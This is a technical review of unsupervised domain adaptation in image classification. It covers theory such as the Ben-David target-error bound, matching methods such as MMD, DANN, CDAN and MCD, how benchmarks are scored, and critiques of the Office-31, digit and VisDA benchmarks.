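# Unsupervised domain adaptation on standard benchmarks and under geographic, subclass and class-proportion shift

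## What unsupervised domain adaptation is and how its benchmarks score it

Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) is a family of machine-learning techniques for building a classifier that works on one kind of data, the target domain, when the only labels available come from another kind, the source domain. The learner also gets unlabelled examples from the target domain. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) gives the example of a model that learns from handwritten digits and then has to read house numbers in street photographs. Both collections show the digits 0 to 9, but they look very different.

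Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. In *A survey on domain adaptation theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) give the example of a spam filter that is trained on a person's office mailbox and then marks much of their private mail as spam when used on their home computer. Image classifiers have the same problem. In *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains*, Saenko, Kulis and colleagues (2010) trained a standard classifier of the time on 31 kinds of object. It classified 54 per cent of new images from the training domain correctly, but only 20 per cent of images from another domain.

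The obvious remedy is to label some target data and train on it, but labels are expensive. Wilson and Cook mention Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which people needed about an hour and a half per image to mark what each region shows. Unlabelled images cost much less, and UDA tries to use them. "Unsupervised" refers only to the target, since the source always has labels. With a few target labels the problem becomes semi-supervised adaptation, and with no target examples during training it becomes domain generalisation. Saenko and colleagues, whose dataset later became a standard test for UDA, used three labelled target images per category in their main experiments.

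Researchers judge a UDA method against two reference models. The source-only model trains on the labelled source data without using any target data. The target-supervised model trains on target labels, which a real user would not have, and gives a rough upper bound. Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017) call it the "oracle" in *VisDA*. On their benchmark, where the source is computer-generated pictures and the target is real photographs, the source-only version of AlexNet (an early deep network for images) reached 28.1 per cent and the target-supervised version 87.3 per cent, leaving a gap of about 59 points for adaptation to narrow.

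### Kinds of shift

Here x is an image and y is its class. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) defines two of the standard terms, covariate shift and label shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images p(x) changes, but the correct label for any given image, p(y|x), does not. This happens when a shop trains a classifier on studio pictures of mugs and then uses it to sort customers' dim phone snapshots of mugs. Under label shift, the class proportions p(y) change, but the distribution of images within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. An example is two identical wildlife cameras, one in a wood with nine deer for every fox and the other in a wood with nine foxes for every deer.

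Subpopulation shift is a change in which kinds of thing make up a class. The dogs in the source photographs might all be retrievers and spaniels, and the dogs in the target photographs terriers and pugs. The label "dog" is right for all of them, but the model has never seen a pug. (BREEDS, a group of datasets made from the large ImageNet collection, produces this situation on purpose.)

The two remaining terms come from Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, who study photographs from different countries. They split an image into a foreground f, the object itself, and a background b, everything around it, and assume that the two are independent once the class is known. The joint distribution then falls into three factors:

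P(x, y) = P(b|y) · P(f|y) · P(y)

A change in the first factor is context shift, as when the same breed of cow stands on a green pasture in the source and on a beach in the target. A change in P(f|y) is design shift. For example, American and Asian mailboxes can serve the same purpose but have very different shapes. A change in P(y), the class proportions, is what Kalluri and colleagues call prior shift. The independence assumption is rough, since expensive sofas tend to stand in expensive rooms, but it gives usable terms for describing how two sets of photographs differ.

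These terms overlap. A change of dog breeds also counts as covariate shift under the formal definition, because a pug is still labelled a dog. Context, design and subpopulation shift all change p(x|y), which label shift assumes is fixed. Real datasets usually mix several kinds of shift. Garg and colleagues call it "relaxed label shift" when class proportions change freely and the appearance of each class changes within limits.

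### Why no method works in general

Unlabelled target images show what the target domain looks like but not what its labels are. Inferring those labels requires an assumption about how the source and target domains are related.

Suppose a digit reader is trained on American handwriting, where a stroke with a hook at the top is a 7. Two post offices then send in unlabelled scans containing exactly the same shapes in the same numbers. In one office the hooked stroke means 7, but in the other, where people write their ones with a long upstroke, it means 1. An adaptation method gets identical input from both offices, so it has no basis for reading the stroke differently, and its reading will be wrong in at least one office.

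Covariate shift rules this example out, since a given shape must then keep its label. It does nothing for shapes that never occur in the source. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that people commonly make:

- the unlabelled source and target data have similar distributions;
- some classifier in the family under consideration has low error on both domains;
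- covariate shift holds.

They proved that if either of the first two assumptions fails, the others together cannot guarantee success for any algorithm without access to target labels. They also looked at a popular correction that gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Some pairs of tasks look the same in all the data the learner receives, yet this reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other.

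The second assumption is harder to check in practice. A user can estimate from unlabelled samples how far apart two domains are, but Redko and colleagues note that estimating whether any single classifier does well on both usually takes at least some target labels, which the UDA user lacks.

Unlabelled target data can provably help in some settings, though it is hard to verify that a problem fits one of them. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the space of possible inputs grows. But they also described settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, and the number of source labels needed falls to what ordinary learning requires.

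Garg and colleagues describe two ways the field has responded. Some researchers fix an assumption such as label shift and derive methods with guarantees. A much larger group proposes heuristics and tests them on benchmark datasets that have target labels the method is not supposed to use. The choice of dataset matters a great deal in this second approach, because it determines, mostly implicitly, how source and target can differ.

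### The standard datasets

Office-31, collected by Saenko and colleagues, covers 31 categories of office objects, such as staplers, keyboards and desk lamps. Its Amazon domain consists of product pictures from Amazon's website, about 90 per category, with studio lighting and usually one standard viewpoint. The DSLR domain has 423 sharp photographs and the webcam domain has 795 noisy, low-resolution ones. Both cameras photographed the same five objects per category. The dataset is small by present standards, with 4,110 images in total according to *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017).

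Researchers build the digit pairs from three collections, using one as the source and another as the target. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers from Google's street photographs, often with parts of neighbouring digits in the frame. *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) reports that SVHN has more than 600,000 images. The shift from SVHN to MNIST is larger than the shift from MNIST to USPS, since MNIST and USPS are both handwritten.

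VisDA-2017 has 12 categories, including aeroplane, car, knife and person. For the source domain, Peng and colleagues rendered 152,397 images from 1,907 3D models, varying the camera angle and lighting direction. The two target domains are 55,388 objects cropped from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and 72,372 crops from YouTube videos. The organisers intended the COCO crops for tuning and the YouTube crops for the final test, so that nobody would tune on the test labels. The 2021 survey, however, describes the benchmark as only the renderings and the COCO crops.

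Office-Home has around 15,500 images of everyday objects in 65 categories, divided into four domains: Art (sketches, paintings and ornaments), Clipart, Product (objects without a background, much like Office-31's Amazon pictures) and Real-World (ordinary photographs).

DomainNet, from 2019, also has one list of classes shared across several kinds of image. Garg and colleagues use four of its domains: clip art, paintings, real photographs and sketches.

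Kalluri and colleagues argue that in datasets of this sort the shift typically comes from a single source, which is style or appearance. This seems roughly right for the digits, VisDA, Office-Home and DomainNet, whose domains differ mostly in medium, camera or rendering software. Office-31 fits a little less well, because going from Amazon to webcam images also changes the background, from a studio to an office, and the particular staplers and lamps shown. Garg and colleagues report that class proportions, p(y), shift little or not at all in most adaptation benchmarks, so they had to create such shifts by resampling the target data.

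### Scoring

A raw accuracy says little about adaptation, because an easy target gives a high number to any model. Kalluri and colleagues therefore report the relative gain, which is the share of the gap between the two reference models that a method closes:

relative gain = 100 × (adapted − source-only) / (target-supervised − source-only)

Suppose the source-only model scores 50 per cent, the adapted model 60 and the target-supervised model 75. The method has gained 10 of a possible 25 points, a relative gain of 40 per cent. If the adapted model had scored 45, the relative gain would have been −20 per cent. This is negative transfer, where the user would have done better to ignore the target data.

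*VisDA* also has a "Gain" column, but Peng and colleagues calculate it by dividing the improvement by the source-only accuracy. DAN, a method that brings source and target features closer together, raised accuracy from 28.1 to 51.6 per cent on the COCO crops, a gain of 83.6 per cent by this measure. As a share of the gap between the source-only and target-supervised models, the same improvement is about 40 per cent. This figure is approximate because Peng and colleagues tested the target-supervised model on a held-out 30 per cent of the real images. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compared the 83.6 with a relative gain from another paper would badly overestimate the method.

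Relative gain also becomes unstable when the gap between the source-only and target-supervised scores is small. If those scores are 72 and 75, an improvement of 1.5 points counts as a 50 per cent gain, though it might only reflect random variation between training runs. The upper bound also depends on the network. The winning entry in the VisDA competition scored 92.8 per cent on the YouTube crops, slightly above the 92.1 of the target-supervised AlexNet. The entry evidently used a different network, since its source-only model scored 45.3 and the source-only AlexNet scored 30.8. Relative gain is meaningful only when the source-only, adapted and target-supervised models share one architecture.

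Then there is the question of what "accuracy" means. Top-1 accuracy is the number of test images whose highest-scoring class is the right one, divided by the number of test images. (Top-5 accuracy, which some benchmarks with many similar classes add, accepts the right class anywhere among the five highest.) Per-class average accuracy works out the accuracy within each class first and then takes the plain mean, so that a class with 50 images counts as much as a class with 5,000. If all classes are the same size the two agree. If not, they can disagree even about whether a method helped. Take an invented target set with 900 mugs and 100 kettles:

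| Model | Mugs correct | Kettles correct | Top-1 | Per-class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 900 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Adapted | 810 | 60 | 87% | 75% |

Adaptation lowered top-1 accuracy by three points but raised the per-class average by twenty-five. Top-1 accuracy is the right measure for a warehouse that handles mostly mugs, and the per-class average is the right one for someone who wants a model that can recognise a kettle.

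VisDA uses the per-class average, and its results show why this matters on real data. DAN improved that average by 23 points on the COCO crops, but the changes varied widely by class. Accuracy rose from 3.7 to 47.4 per cent on bicycles and fell from 52.2 to 31.9 per cent on cars. The top-1 result would therefore depend on how many cars the target contains.

Top-1 accuracy also changes with the class proportions, even if the model stays the same. A classifier that recognises 90 per cent of mugs and 40 per cent of kettles scores 85 per cent on a target with nine mugs to each kettle and 45 per cent on a target with nine kettles to each mug.

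### The question in dispute

UDA methods often beat the source-only model by a wide margin on the standard datasets. There are four competing views on how much of that margin comes from the methods and how much comes from the datasets. The part that comes from the methods would carry over to photographs from another country, unfamiliar subclasses or other class proportions.

Many developers of these methods credit distribution matching for the gains, and both theory and benchmark results support them. Distribution matching trains features until source and target examples are statistically hard to tell apart. Critics say that benchmarks such as Office-31, the digit datasets and VisDA overstate the gains. A more specific objection is that matching does harm when the two domains have different class proportions, because the method then has to align images of one class with images of another.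 Advocates of self-training prefer to have the model label target images and spread those labels to similar images, which doesn't require the two domains to look alike.

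## The case for matching source and target features

The intuition behind distribution matching is that if a network computes nearly the same features for a studio picture of a stapler as for a webcam picture of one, a classifier that recognises the first should recognise the second. Proponents can also point to a theorem that makes this intuition precise, and to benchmark results that looked impressive when they appeared.

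### The bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the theorem for classifiers that choose between two classes. Suppose a learner picks its classifier from a family H, for example all the functions that one network can compute with different weights. Then for every classifier h in H,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ

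The source error is the easy part, because the source has labels and the learner can simply count mistakes.

The second term, ½ d, measures the distance between the source and target images and can be computed without labels. Ben-David and colleagues call d the HΔH-divergence. Two classifiers from H may disagree at different rates on source and target images, and ½ d is the largest difference between these rates for any pair in H. For example, two mug-and-kettle classifiers that differ only in how they handle dark backgrounds might disagree on 2 per cent of studio pictures and 30 per cent of phone snapshots, in which case ½ d is at least 0.28.

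The third term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both domains, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good target classifier. They regard a small λ as the relevant case for domain adaptation. With a source error of 5 per cent, ½ d of 0.10 and λ of 0.03, the target error is at most 18 per cent.

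The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On the target, h can only be wrong where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most ½ d. On the source, they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½ d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

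An ordinary statistical distance between distributions would also give a valid bound, but a learner can't estimate it accurately from a finite sample. The divergence d avoids this problem because it measures only the differences that the classifiers in H can detect. Its sampling error shrinks as the number of unlabelled images grows.

Ben-David and colleagues also describe a practical way to estimate a closely related divergence. The method is to train a classifier to tell source images (labelled 0) from target images (labelled 1). If the classifier has an error rate e on new images, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e). The distance is therefore 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing (e = 0.5) and 2 when it is perfect (e = 0). At a distance of 2, the ½ d term alone is 1, so the bound is at least 100 per cent and doesn't constrain the target error.

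That second case is common with raw images, since a network can easily tell a rendered car from a photographed one. But the theorem also applies to the features inside a network, which the learner can choose. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, already called a good feature representation a crucial factor. To make the bound small, the learner can look for features on which a classifier has low source error and a domain classifier cannot easily tell source from target.

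### MMD: matching feature means in a kernel space

Moving the averages of two sets of features together is the most direct way to make the sets alike, but it is not enough by itself. Suppose a network computes one feature, whose values are −1 and +1 on two source images and 0 on both of two target images. Both averages are 0, though the two sets have no value in common.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) gets around this by comparing averages in a much larger space. It uses a kernel k(a, b), a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 when the vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Each kernel corresponds to a space in which every image becomes a point and k is the inner product between points. The squared distance between the average source point and the average target point is then

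MMD² = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(t, t′) − 2 × mean k(s, t)

where s and s′ run over source features, and t and t′ over target features. The formula needs only the kernel scores, so nobody has to write down the larger space. In the example above, with k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), the three averages are 0.57, 1 and 0.61, and MMD² is about 0.35. The measure picks up the difference that the plain averages missed. As Wilson and Cook explain, for suitable kernels the MMD between two full distributions is zero only if the distributions are identical.

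In MMD-based adaptation, each training step passes a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images through the same network. It then updates the network to reduce the classification loss on the source batch plus a weighted MMD between the two batches of features. DAN, whose VisDA results appeared above, combines several kernels in its MMD. It keeps the lower layers of a network trained on the source and applies the MMD to the higher ones, because those transfer less well between domains.

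CORAL compares covariances, which measure how features vary together. Wilson and Cook describe it as similar to MMD with a polynomial kernel.

### DANN: a domain classifier with a reversed gradient

With MMD, the designer fixes the measure of distance in advance by choosing a kernel. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) has the network learn this measure instead. Its method, DANN, builds into training the domain classifier that Ben-David and colleagues used to estimate the divergence.

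DANN has three components. A feature extractor turns an image into a vector of features, a label predictor assigns a class to that vector, and a domain classifier estimates the probability that it came from the source or the target. The training objective is

E = mean label loss on source − w × (mean domain loss on source + mean domain loss on target)

The domain loss for one image is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the domain classifier gives to the image's true domain. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. The weight w sets the trade-off between classifying well and matching the domains. (Ganin and colleagues write it as λ, but it is unrelated to the λ in the bound.) Training adjusts the feature extractor and the label predictor to make E smaller, and adjusts the domain classifier to make E larger, which lowers the domain loss.

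In the image experiments one step went as follows:

1. The batch held 128 images, half from the source with labels and half from the target without.
2. All 128 went through the feature extractor. The label predictor classified the source features, and the domain classifier judged all of them.
3. The label predictor's weights moved to reduce the label loss, and the domain classifier's weights moved to reduce the domain loss.
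4. The feature extractor's weights moved to reduce the label loss and to increase the domain loss.

The last step needs the gradient of the domain loss with its sign flipped. Ganin and colleagues do this with a "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass. Without the flip, the feature extractor would learn to help the domain classifier, and source and target features would drift further apart. The layer has no weights and takes little code, so a developer can add DANN to almost any network that trains by backpropagation.

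At the start of training, the domain classifier is nearly random and its gradients are mostly noise, so Ganin and colleagues raised w for the feature extractor gradually from 0 to 1, with w = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1, where p is now the fraction of training completed. The weight is about 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. They report that they did not tune this schedule. After training, the user discards the domain classifier and keeps the other two components.

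They illustrated the mechanism with a small experiment. The source was two interlocking crescents of points, one per class, and the target was the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units separated the source classes but misclassified part of the target. DANN, with the same architecture, classified both domains perfectly. Some hidden units in the ordinary network roughly tracked the rotation, and so carried information about the domain, but none in the DANN network did.

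Results on real text were less clear-cut. Ganin and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews of one type of product and tested on another. DANN made the two types of review harder to tell apart than an ordinary network did, as intended. It was more accurate on nine of twelve tasks, equal on one and less accurate on two, but the average improvement was only 0.2 points. They also looked at mSDA, an older technique that learns features by reconstructing corrupted inputs. Its features helped adaptation even though they made the domains easier to tell apart, which Ganin and colleagues admit seems to contradict the theory. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because the bound is only an upper limit on target error, but it shows that target accuracy can improve without a smaller divergence.

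### What CDAN, MCD, MDD and MCC change

MMD and DANN compare all source features with all target features and ignore classes. A network could therefore match the two domains overall while placing target kettles among source mugs. Four later methods use the classifier's predictions on target images to reduce this risk.

CDAN (conditional domain adversarial network) keeps the domain classifier and the reversed gradient but gives the domain classifier every feature multiplied by every class probability. With 256 features and 31 classes, that is 7,936 numbers. If the label predictor is almost certain that an image shows a mug, the block of numbers for mugs contains the features nearly unchanged, and the other blocks are close to zero. The domain classifier then mostly compares source mugs with target images predicted to be mugs. Wilson and Cook explain that this helps because such data often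 have several separate clusters, which a single overall comparison does not account for. A variant of CDAN also gives more weight to images with confident predictions.

MCD (maximum classifier discrepancy) has no domain classifier. It puts two label predictors on top of one feature extractor and trains in a repeating cycle:

1. Both predictors and the feature extractor learn to classify source images.
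2. With the feature extractor frozen, the two predictors learn to disagree as much as possible on target images while still classifying the source correctly. They end up disagreeing on target images that lie far from the source examples of any class.
3. With the predictors frozen, the feature extractor learns to remove that disagreement, which moves those target images towards regions where the source examples settle the answer.

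This is close to the divergence in the bound, which also depends on how differently two classifiers behave on the two domains.

MDD (margin disparity discrepancy) changes both the theory and the training. The original divergence requires a search over all pairs of classifiers, which is hard in practice and makes the bound looser than necessary. MDD fixes one member of the pair as the classifier being trained and searches only over the other. It also replaces the error count with a margin loss, which takes into account how far the correct class's score lies above the others. This suits networks with many classes because they output scores. During training, an auxiliary classifier learns to agree with the main one on source images and disagree with it on target images, while a reversed gradient trains the feature extractor to prevent this.

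Minimum class confusion (MCC) measures confusion between classes from the classifier's predictions on a batch of target images, without comparing the domains. An image with probabilities of 0.5 for mug and 0.5 for kettle adds their product, 0.25, to the confusion between the two classes, while one with 0.95 and 0.05 adds only about 0.05. MCC softens the probabilities, gives more weight to images with more certain predictions, adjusts for how often each class appears in the batch, and then trains the network to reduce the total confusion. Researchers often test it alongside matching methods or add it to them, but its reasoning is closer to that of self-training methods such as FixMatch and SENTRY.

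### The early gains

Ganin and colleagues compared DANN with a source-only model and a target-supervised model on four pairs of image collections. One collection, MNIST-M, consists of MNIST digits blended with patches of colour photographs. Another contains synthetic numbers made from computer fonts, and a third contains artificial traffic signs that stood in for real ones in 43 classes.

| Source → target | Source-only | DANN | Target-supervised | Relative gain |
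|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.25% | 76.66% | 95.96% | 56% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.74% | 91.09% | 92.20% | 80% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.90% | 73.85% | 99.42% | 43% |
| Synthetic signs → real signs | 79.00% | 88.65% | 99.80% | 46% |

Each relative gain is calculated from the accuracies in its row. For MNIST-M, Ganin and colleagues report a relative gain of 52.9 per cent, which does not match their accuracies, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

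These results were persuasive because the comparison gave the competing method, subspace alignment, an advantage over DANN. Ganin and colleagues chose its one important setting using accuracy on the target test set. Subspace alignment still reached only 59.32 per cent on SVHN to MNIST, and on synthetic numbers it fell slightly below the source-only model. Plots of the features also showed that adaptation worked better where the source and target features overlapped more.

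The same paper reports that in the opposite direction, from MNIST to SVHN, DANN did not improve on the source-only accuracy of about 25 per cent. Ganin and colleagues suggest that the features were harder to match because a model trained on the plain MNIST digits separates the two domains much more sharply than one trained on the varied SVHN images.

On Office-31, Ganin and colleagues started from AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet, because the dataset is too small to train a deep network from scratch. Going from Amazon product pictures to webcam photographs, the source-only model scored 64.2 per cent, DAN 68.5 and DANN 73.0. The claim of a large improvement on this dataset depends on that one task, where DANN gained 8.8 points over the source-only model. The other two tasks left little room for improvement. From DSLR to webcam, the source-only model scored 96.1 per cent and DANN 96.4, and from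 webcam to DSLR they scored 97.8 and 99.2. Ganin and colleagues gave no target-supervised result for Office-31, so readers cannot calculate a relative gain from their figures.

Wilson and Cook's survey gives different accuracies for SVHN to MNIST: 59.19 per cent for the source-only model, 71.07 for DANN and 99.51 for the target-supervised model. These come from the earlier conference version of the DANN work, and they give a relative gain of 29 per cent instead of 43. The survey also quotes 67.1, 73.6 and 99.2 for the same three models from the work on CyCADA, a later method, which would make the gain about 20 per cent. DANN beat the source-only model every time, but its lead depended heavily on the source-only accuracy, which varied by 12 points. Wilson and Cook warn that published accuracies come from different architectures, settings, data augmentation and random starting points.

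A better argument for matching in general is that two quite different methods, MMD and DANN, gave similar gains. The survey quotes results for both from a single paper by Bousmalis and colleagues. On SVHN to MNIST, the source-only model scored 59.2 per cent, MMD 71.1 and DANN 70.7. On MNIST-M, the scores were 56.6, 76.9 and 77.4. MMD has no adversary, which suggests that the gains don't depend on something peculiar to adversarial training.

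Later methods scored much higher. Wilson and Cook list 96.2 per cent for MCD on SVHN to MNIST. On Amazon to webcam they list 94.5 for CAN, which guesses target classes by clustering and then applies a form of MMD within each class. CAN used ResNet-50, a stronger network than the AlexNet behind DANN's 73.0, so better matching can explain only part of the increase.

### The premise about the third term

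DANN reduces two of the three terms in the bound, and the argument for it depends on the third, λ, staying small. But λ measures the best that a classifier can do on the features, so it changes as DANN changes them. Assuming that λ stays small would be reasonable if the features were fixed, because λ would then be fixed too.

Feature matching can fail even when both terms that DANN can measure are perfect. Suppose a feature extractor puts source mugs in one region and source kettles in another, but puts target mugs in the kettle region and target kettles in the mug region. The source error is zero, and if mugs and kettles are equally common in both domains, the domain classifier can do no better than chance, yet every target prediction is wrong. The best joint classifier on these features has a combined source and target error of 100 per cent, so the theorem still holds but guarantees nothing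 about target error.

Training on source labels does not rule this out. It separates the classes in the source, which keeps the source part of λ low, but the target part depends on labels the learner does not have. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, conclude that the theory of Ben-David and colleagues is not enough to justify DANN, and prove that exact matching must cause target errors when class proportions differ.

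They then work out conditions under which matching succeeds. An image must have the same correct label in both domains. The target must consist of connected clusters, each belonging to one class and overlapping with the source. The feature extractor must be continuous, meaning that a small change to an image changes its features only slightly, and it must leave a gap between the source classes. If the target features then fall only where there are source features, and at comparable density, a classifier that makes no errors on the source also makes none on the target.

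In their example, the source has small and medium cats and dogs, and the target has medium and large ones. Medium dogs occur in both domains, so source labels determine where their features belong. A chain of slightly larger dogs leads from a medium dog to a large one, and the features move only a little at each step. Matching keeps all of these features inside the cat region or the dog region, and small steps can't cross the gap between the two, so the large dogs end up with the other dogs. Wu and colleagues also prove a more general bound for imperfect cases, which grows with the share of target images that no such chain connects to the source.

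The standard benchmarks satisfy the simpler conditions fairly well. A handwritten seven has the same label in MNIST and USPS, and a stapler has the same label in an Amazon picture and a webcam picture. Garg and colleagues found that class proportions also mostly match between source and target.

The overlap condition is more doubtful. Product pictures on white backgrounds and noisy webcam photographs have no images in common, and it is hard to imagine a chain of small steps between them that stays inside the data. Wu and colleagues accept that their assumptions may not cover disjoint domains, even where people expect adaptation to work. Pretraining on ImageNet probably helps by placing many images of staplers near one another in feature space before adaptation begins, but this explanation is plausible rather than proven.

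In their experiments, matching works when the classes are balanced. DANN raised accuracy from 66.7 to 78.5 per cent on MNIST to USPS, and from 49.4 to 81.9 per cent on USPS to MNIST. These gains suggest that λ stayed reasonably small for those digits, but they provide little evidence about problems where the classes or their proportions differ between source and target.

### Matching in more recent work

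At least one recent matching method still relies on the same benchmarks for its classification results. *Geometric Moment Alignment for Domain Adaptation via Siegel Embeddings* (Gharib, Hartmann and Klami, 2025) combines the mean and covariance of each domain's features into a single matrix, then measures the distance between the source and target matrices along the curved space that such matrices form. Earlier methods mostly used straight-line distance. The paper tests classification only on Office-31 and VisDA-2017, though one paper can't establish what the rest of the field does.

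Their comparison is cleaner than many older ones because every method uses the same pretrained ResNet-50 and the same number of features. On five Office-31 tasks, the source-only model averaged 71.2 per cent, the best competing method 76.8 and theirs 78.9. They left out webcam to DSLR because accuracy there is nearly perfect without adaptation. On VisDA, they chose settings on the COCO crops and reported results on the YouTube crops, as the benchmark's organisers intended. The source-only model scored 34.5 per cent and the new method 74.8. A competing method that also uses a curved distance scored 73.6, a small difference given that both scores varied by 1 to 2 points between runs. Gharib and colleagues say the best current systems score clearly higher, with stronger networks and additions such as pseudo-labels.

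Gharib and colleagues also prove a bound of the same form as that of Ben-David and colleagues. The target error is at most the source error, plus a term that grows with one of their distances, plus a term γ for how much the correct labelling differs between the domains. They consider only problems where γ is zero. The bound applies to the distributions of the inputs, but training reduces the distance between summaries of the features, and two sets of features can have the same means and covariances but quite different distributions. Gharib and colleagues acknowledge that when γ is not negligible, reducing the distance is not enough, whatever the method.

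## The case that Office-31, digits and VisDA overstate the gains

Most of the evidence for distribution matching comes from a few datasets. *Adaptiope* (Ringwald and Stiefelhagen, 2021) reviewed 14 UDA papers from CVPR 2020, a large computer-vision conference. It found that 78 per cent of them reported results on Office-31, with VisDA and the digit datasets the next most common.

Critics argue that these datasets are too small and too easy, that many of their labels are wrong, and that they resemble the photographs on which researchers pretrain their networks. If so, a large gain on Office-31 or VisDA may not carry over to other problems. But one of these flaws has made the gains look smaller than they were.

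### The size of Office-31

Published counts of the images in Office-31 differ. Saenko and colleagues gave a total of 4,652 when they introduced the dataset, and its web page, UMass Lowell's *Domain Adaptation for Object recognition*, repeats that number. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen count 4,110. The files that researchers download support the lower figure, because *Office31* in PyTorch Adapt, a code library for domain adaptation, checks for the same counts that Ringwald and Stiefelhagen give.

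| Domain | Images | Value of one image in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2,817 | 0.04 points |
| DSLR | 498 | 0.20 points |
| Webcam | 795 | 0.13 points |

The correct total for the 31-category benchmark is 4,110 images. The larger total of 4,652 probably includes pictures that Saenko and colleagues collected of 17 individual objects, such as one particular can of coffee. They list 534 DSLR photographs of these objects and about two Amazon pictures of each, or roughly 570 images, which is close to, but not exactly, the difference of 542 between the two totals. Their paper also reports 423 DSLR images for the 31 categories, while the files contain 498.

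Each photograph in the DSLR domain accounts for 0.2 points of accuracy, so a one-point lead there means five more photographs classified correctly. The photographs also aren't independent, because they show only 155 objects, five per category, each photographed about three times. Misclassifying one object from every angle lowers accuracy by about 0.65 points.

*Domain Separation Networks* (Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues, 2016) uses backpacks to illustrate the problem in Office-31. The 12 backpack images in the DSLR domain show five backpacks, and the 29 in the webcam domain show the same five in similar poses. A network that adapts from webcam to DSLR therefore has labels for the same objects it will be tested on, and only has to recognise them through a better camera.

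If a method classifies 93 per cent of the 498 DSLR photographs correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, assuming the photographs are independent. The photographs show only 155 objects, and if those of each object are either all classified correctly or all misclassified, the standard error rises to about 2 points. Two methods tested on the same photographs share much of this error, so the difference between their scores can be more precise than either score. Even so, a one-point lead may not reappear on a new set of office objects.

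Some classes have very few images. The DSLR domain has only seven images of rulers, so a model that never recognises a ruler loses just 1.4 points of top-1 accuracy. Holding out images for a separate test makes the shortage worse. PyTorch Adapt's split leaves 100 DSLR images for testing, so each one is worth a point. Most papers instead score a method on the same target images that it saw, without labels, during training.

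### Scores near the ceiling

Two of the six Office-31 tasks leave almost no room for improvement. In Ringwald and Stiefelhagen's experiments, a source-only ResNet-50 scored 99.1 per cent from webcam to DSLR, getting four or five photographs wrong, and 96.3 per cent from DSLR to webcam.

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, illustrate how hard it has become to tell methods apart here. They trained networks with MDD, the matching method that pits an auxiliary classifier against the main one, and then continued training with FixMatch, which teaches a network to give a heavily altered copy of an image the same label as a lightly altered copy. The table shows accuracy and its standard deviation across runs.

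| Task | MDD | MDD, then FixMatch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon → webcam | 94.97 ± 0.70 | 95.47 ± 0.95 | +0.50 |
| DSLR → webcam | 98.78 ± 0.07 | 98.32 ± 0.19 | −0.46 |
| Webcam → DSLR | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 0 |
| Amazon → DSLR | 92.77 ± 0.72 | 93.71 ± 0.23 | +0.94 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 75.64 ± 1.53 | 76.64 ± 1.91 | +1.00 |
| Webcam → Amazon | 72.82 ± 0.52 | 74.93 ± 1.15 | +2.11 |
| Average | 89.16 | 89.84 | +0.68 |

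FixMatch raised the average by 0.68 points. Most of that came from the two tasks with Amazon as the target, and on one of them the standard deviation was larger than the improvement. On Amazon to DSLR, the 0.94-point improvement means fewer than five more photographs classified correctly. The webcam to Amazon result is more convincing, because 2.11 points is about 59 photographs and exceeds the spread of either method. Cai and colleagues call the combination a preliminary attempt, and these results support a small benefit at most.

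Saturation of this kind, however, shrinks the gain over the source-only model rather than inflating it. In the experiments of Ringwald and Stiefelhagen, CAN, which applies a form of MMD within guessed classes, beat the source-only model by an average of 10.3 points over all six tasks and 14.7 points without the two nearly perfect ones. Researchers do lose the ability to rank good methods, because the remaining differences between them are about the size of the noise.

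Methods approached the scores of target-supervised models at different times on different digit pairs. In 2016 Bousmalis and colleagues' best method scored 91.2 per cent from synthetic digits to SVHN, against 92.4 for the target-supervised model, but only 82.7 against 99.5 from SVHN to MNIST. In 2018 Wilson and Cook listed 96.2 for MCD on the latter pair, and in 2021 Ringwald and Stiefelhagen described the digit tasks as "almost solved".

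MNIST to SVHN, where DANN had brought no improvement, is the exception. In *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Zhang and Harada (2019) call most of their digit scenarios relatively easy but identify this pair as one where the correct labelling differs between domains. One version of their method relies on pseudo-labels for the target, and they explain that these are reliable on the easy pairs. An easy benchmark can therefore also make a method's assumptions look safer than they would be elsewhere.

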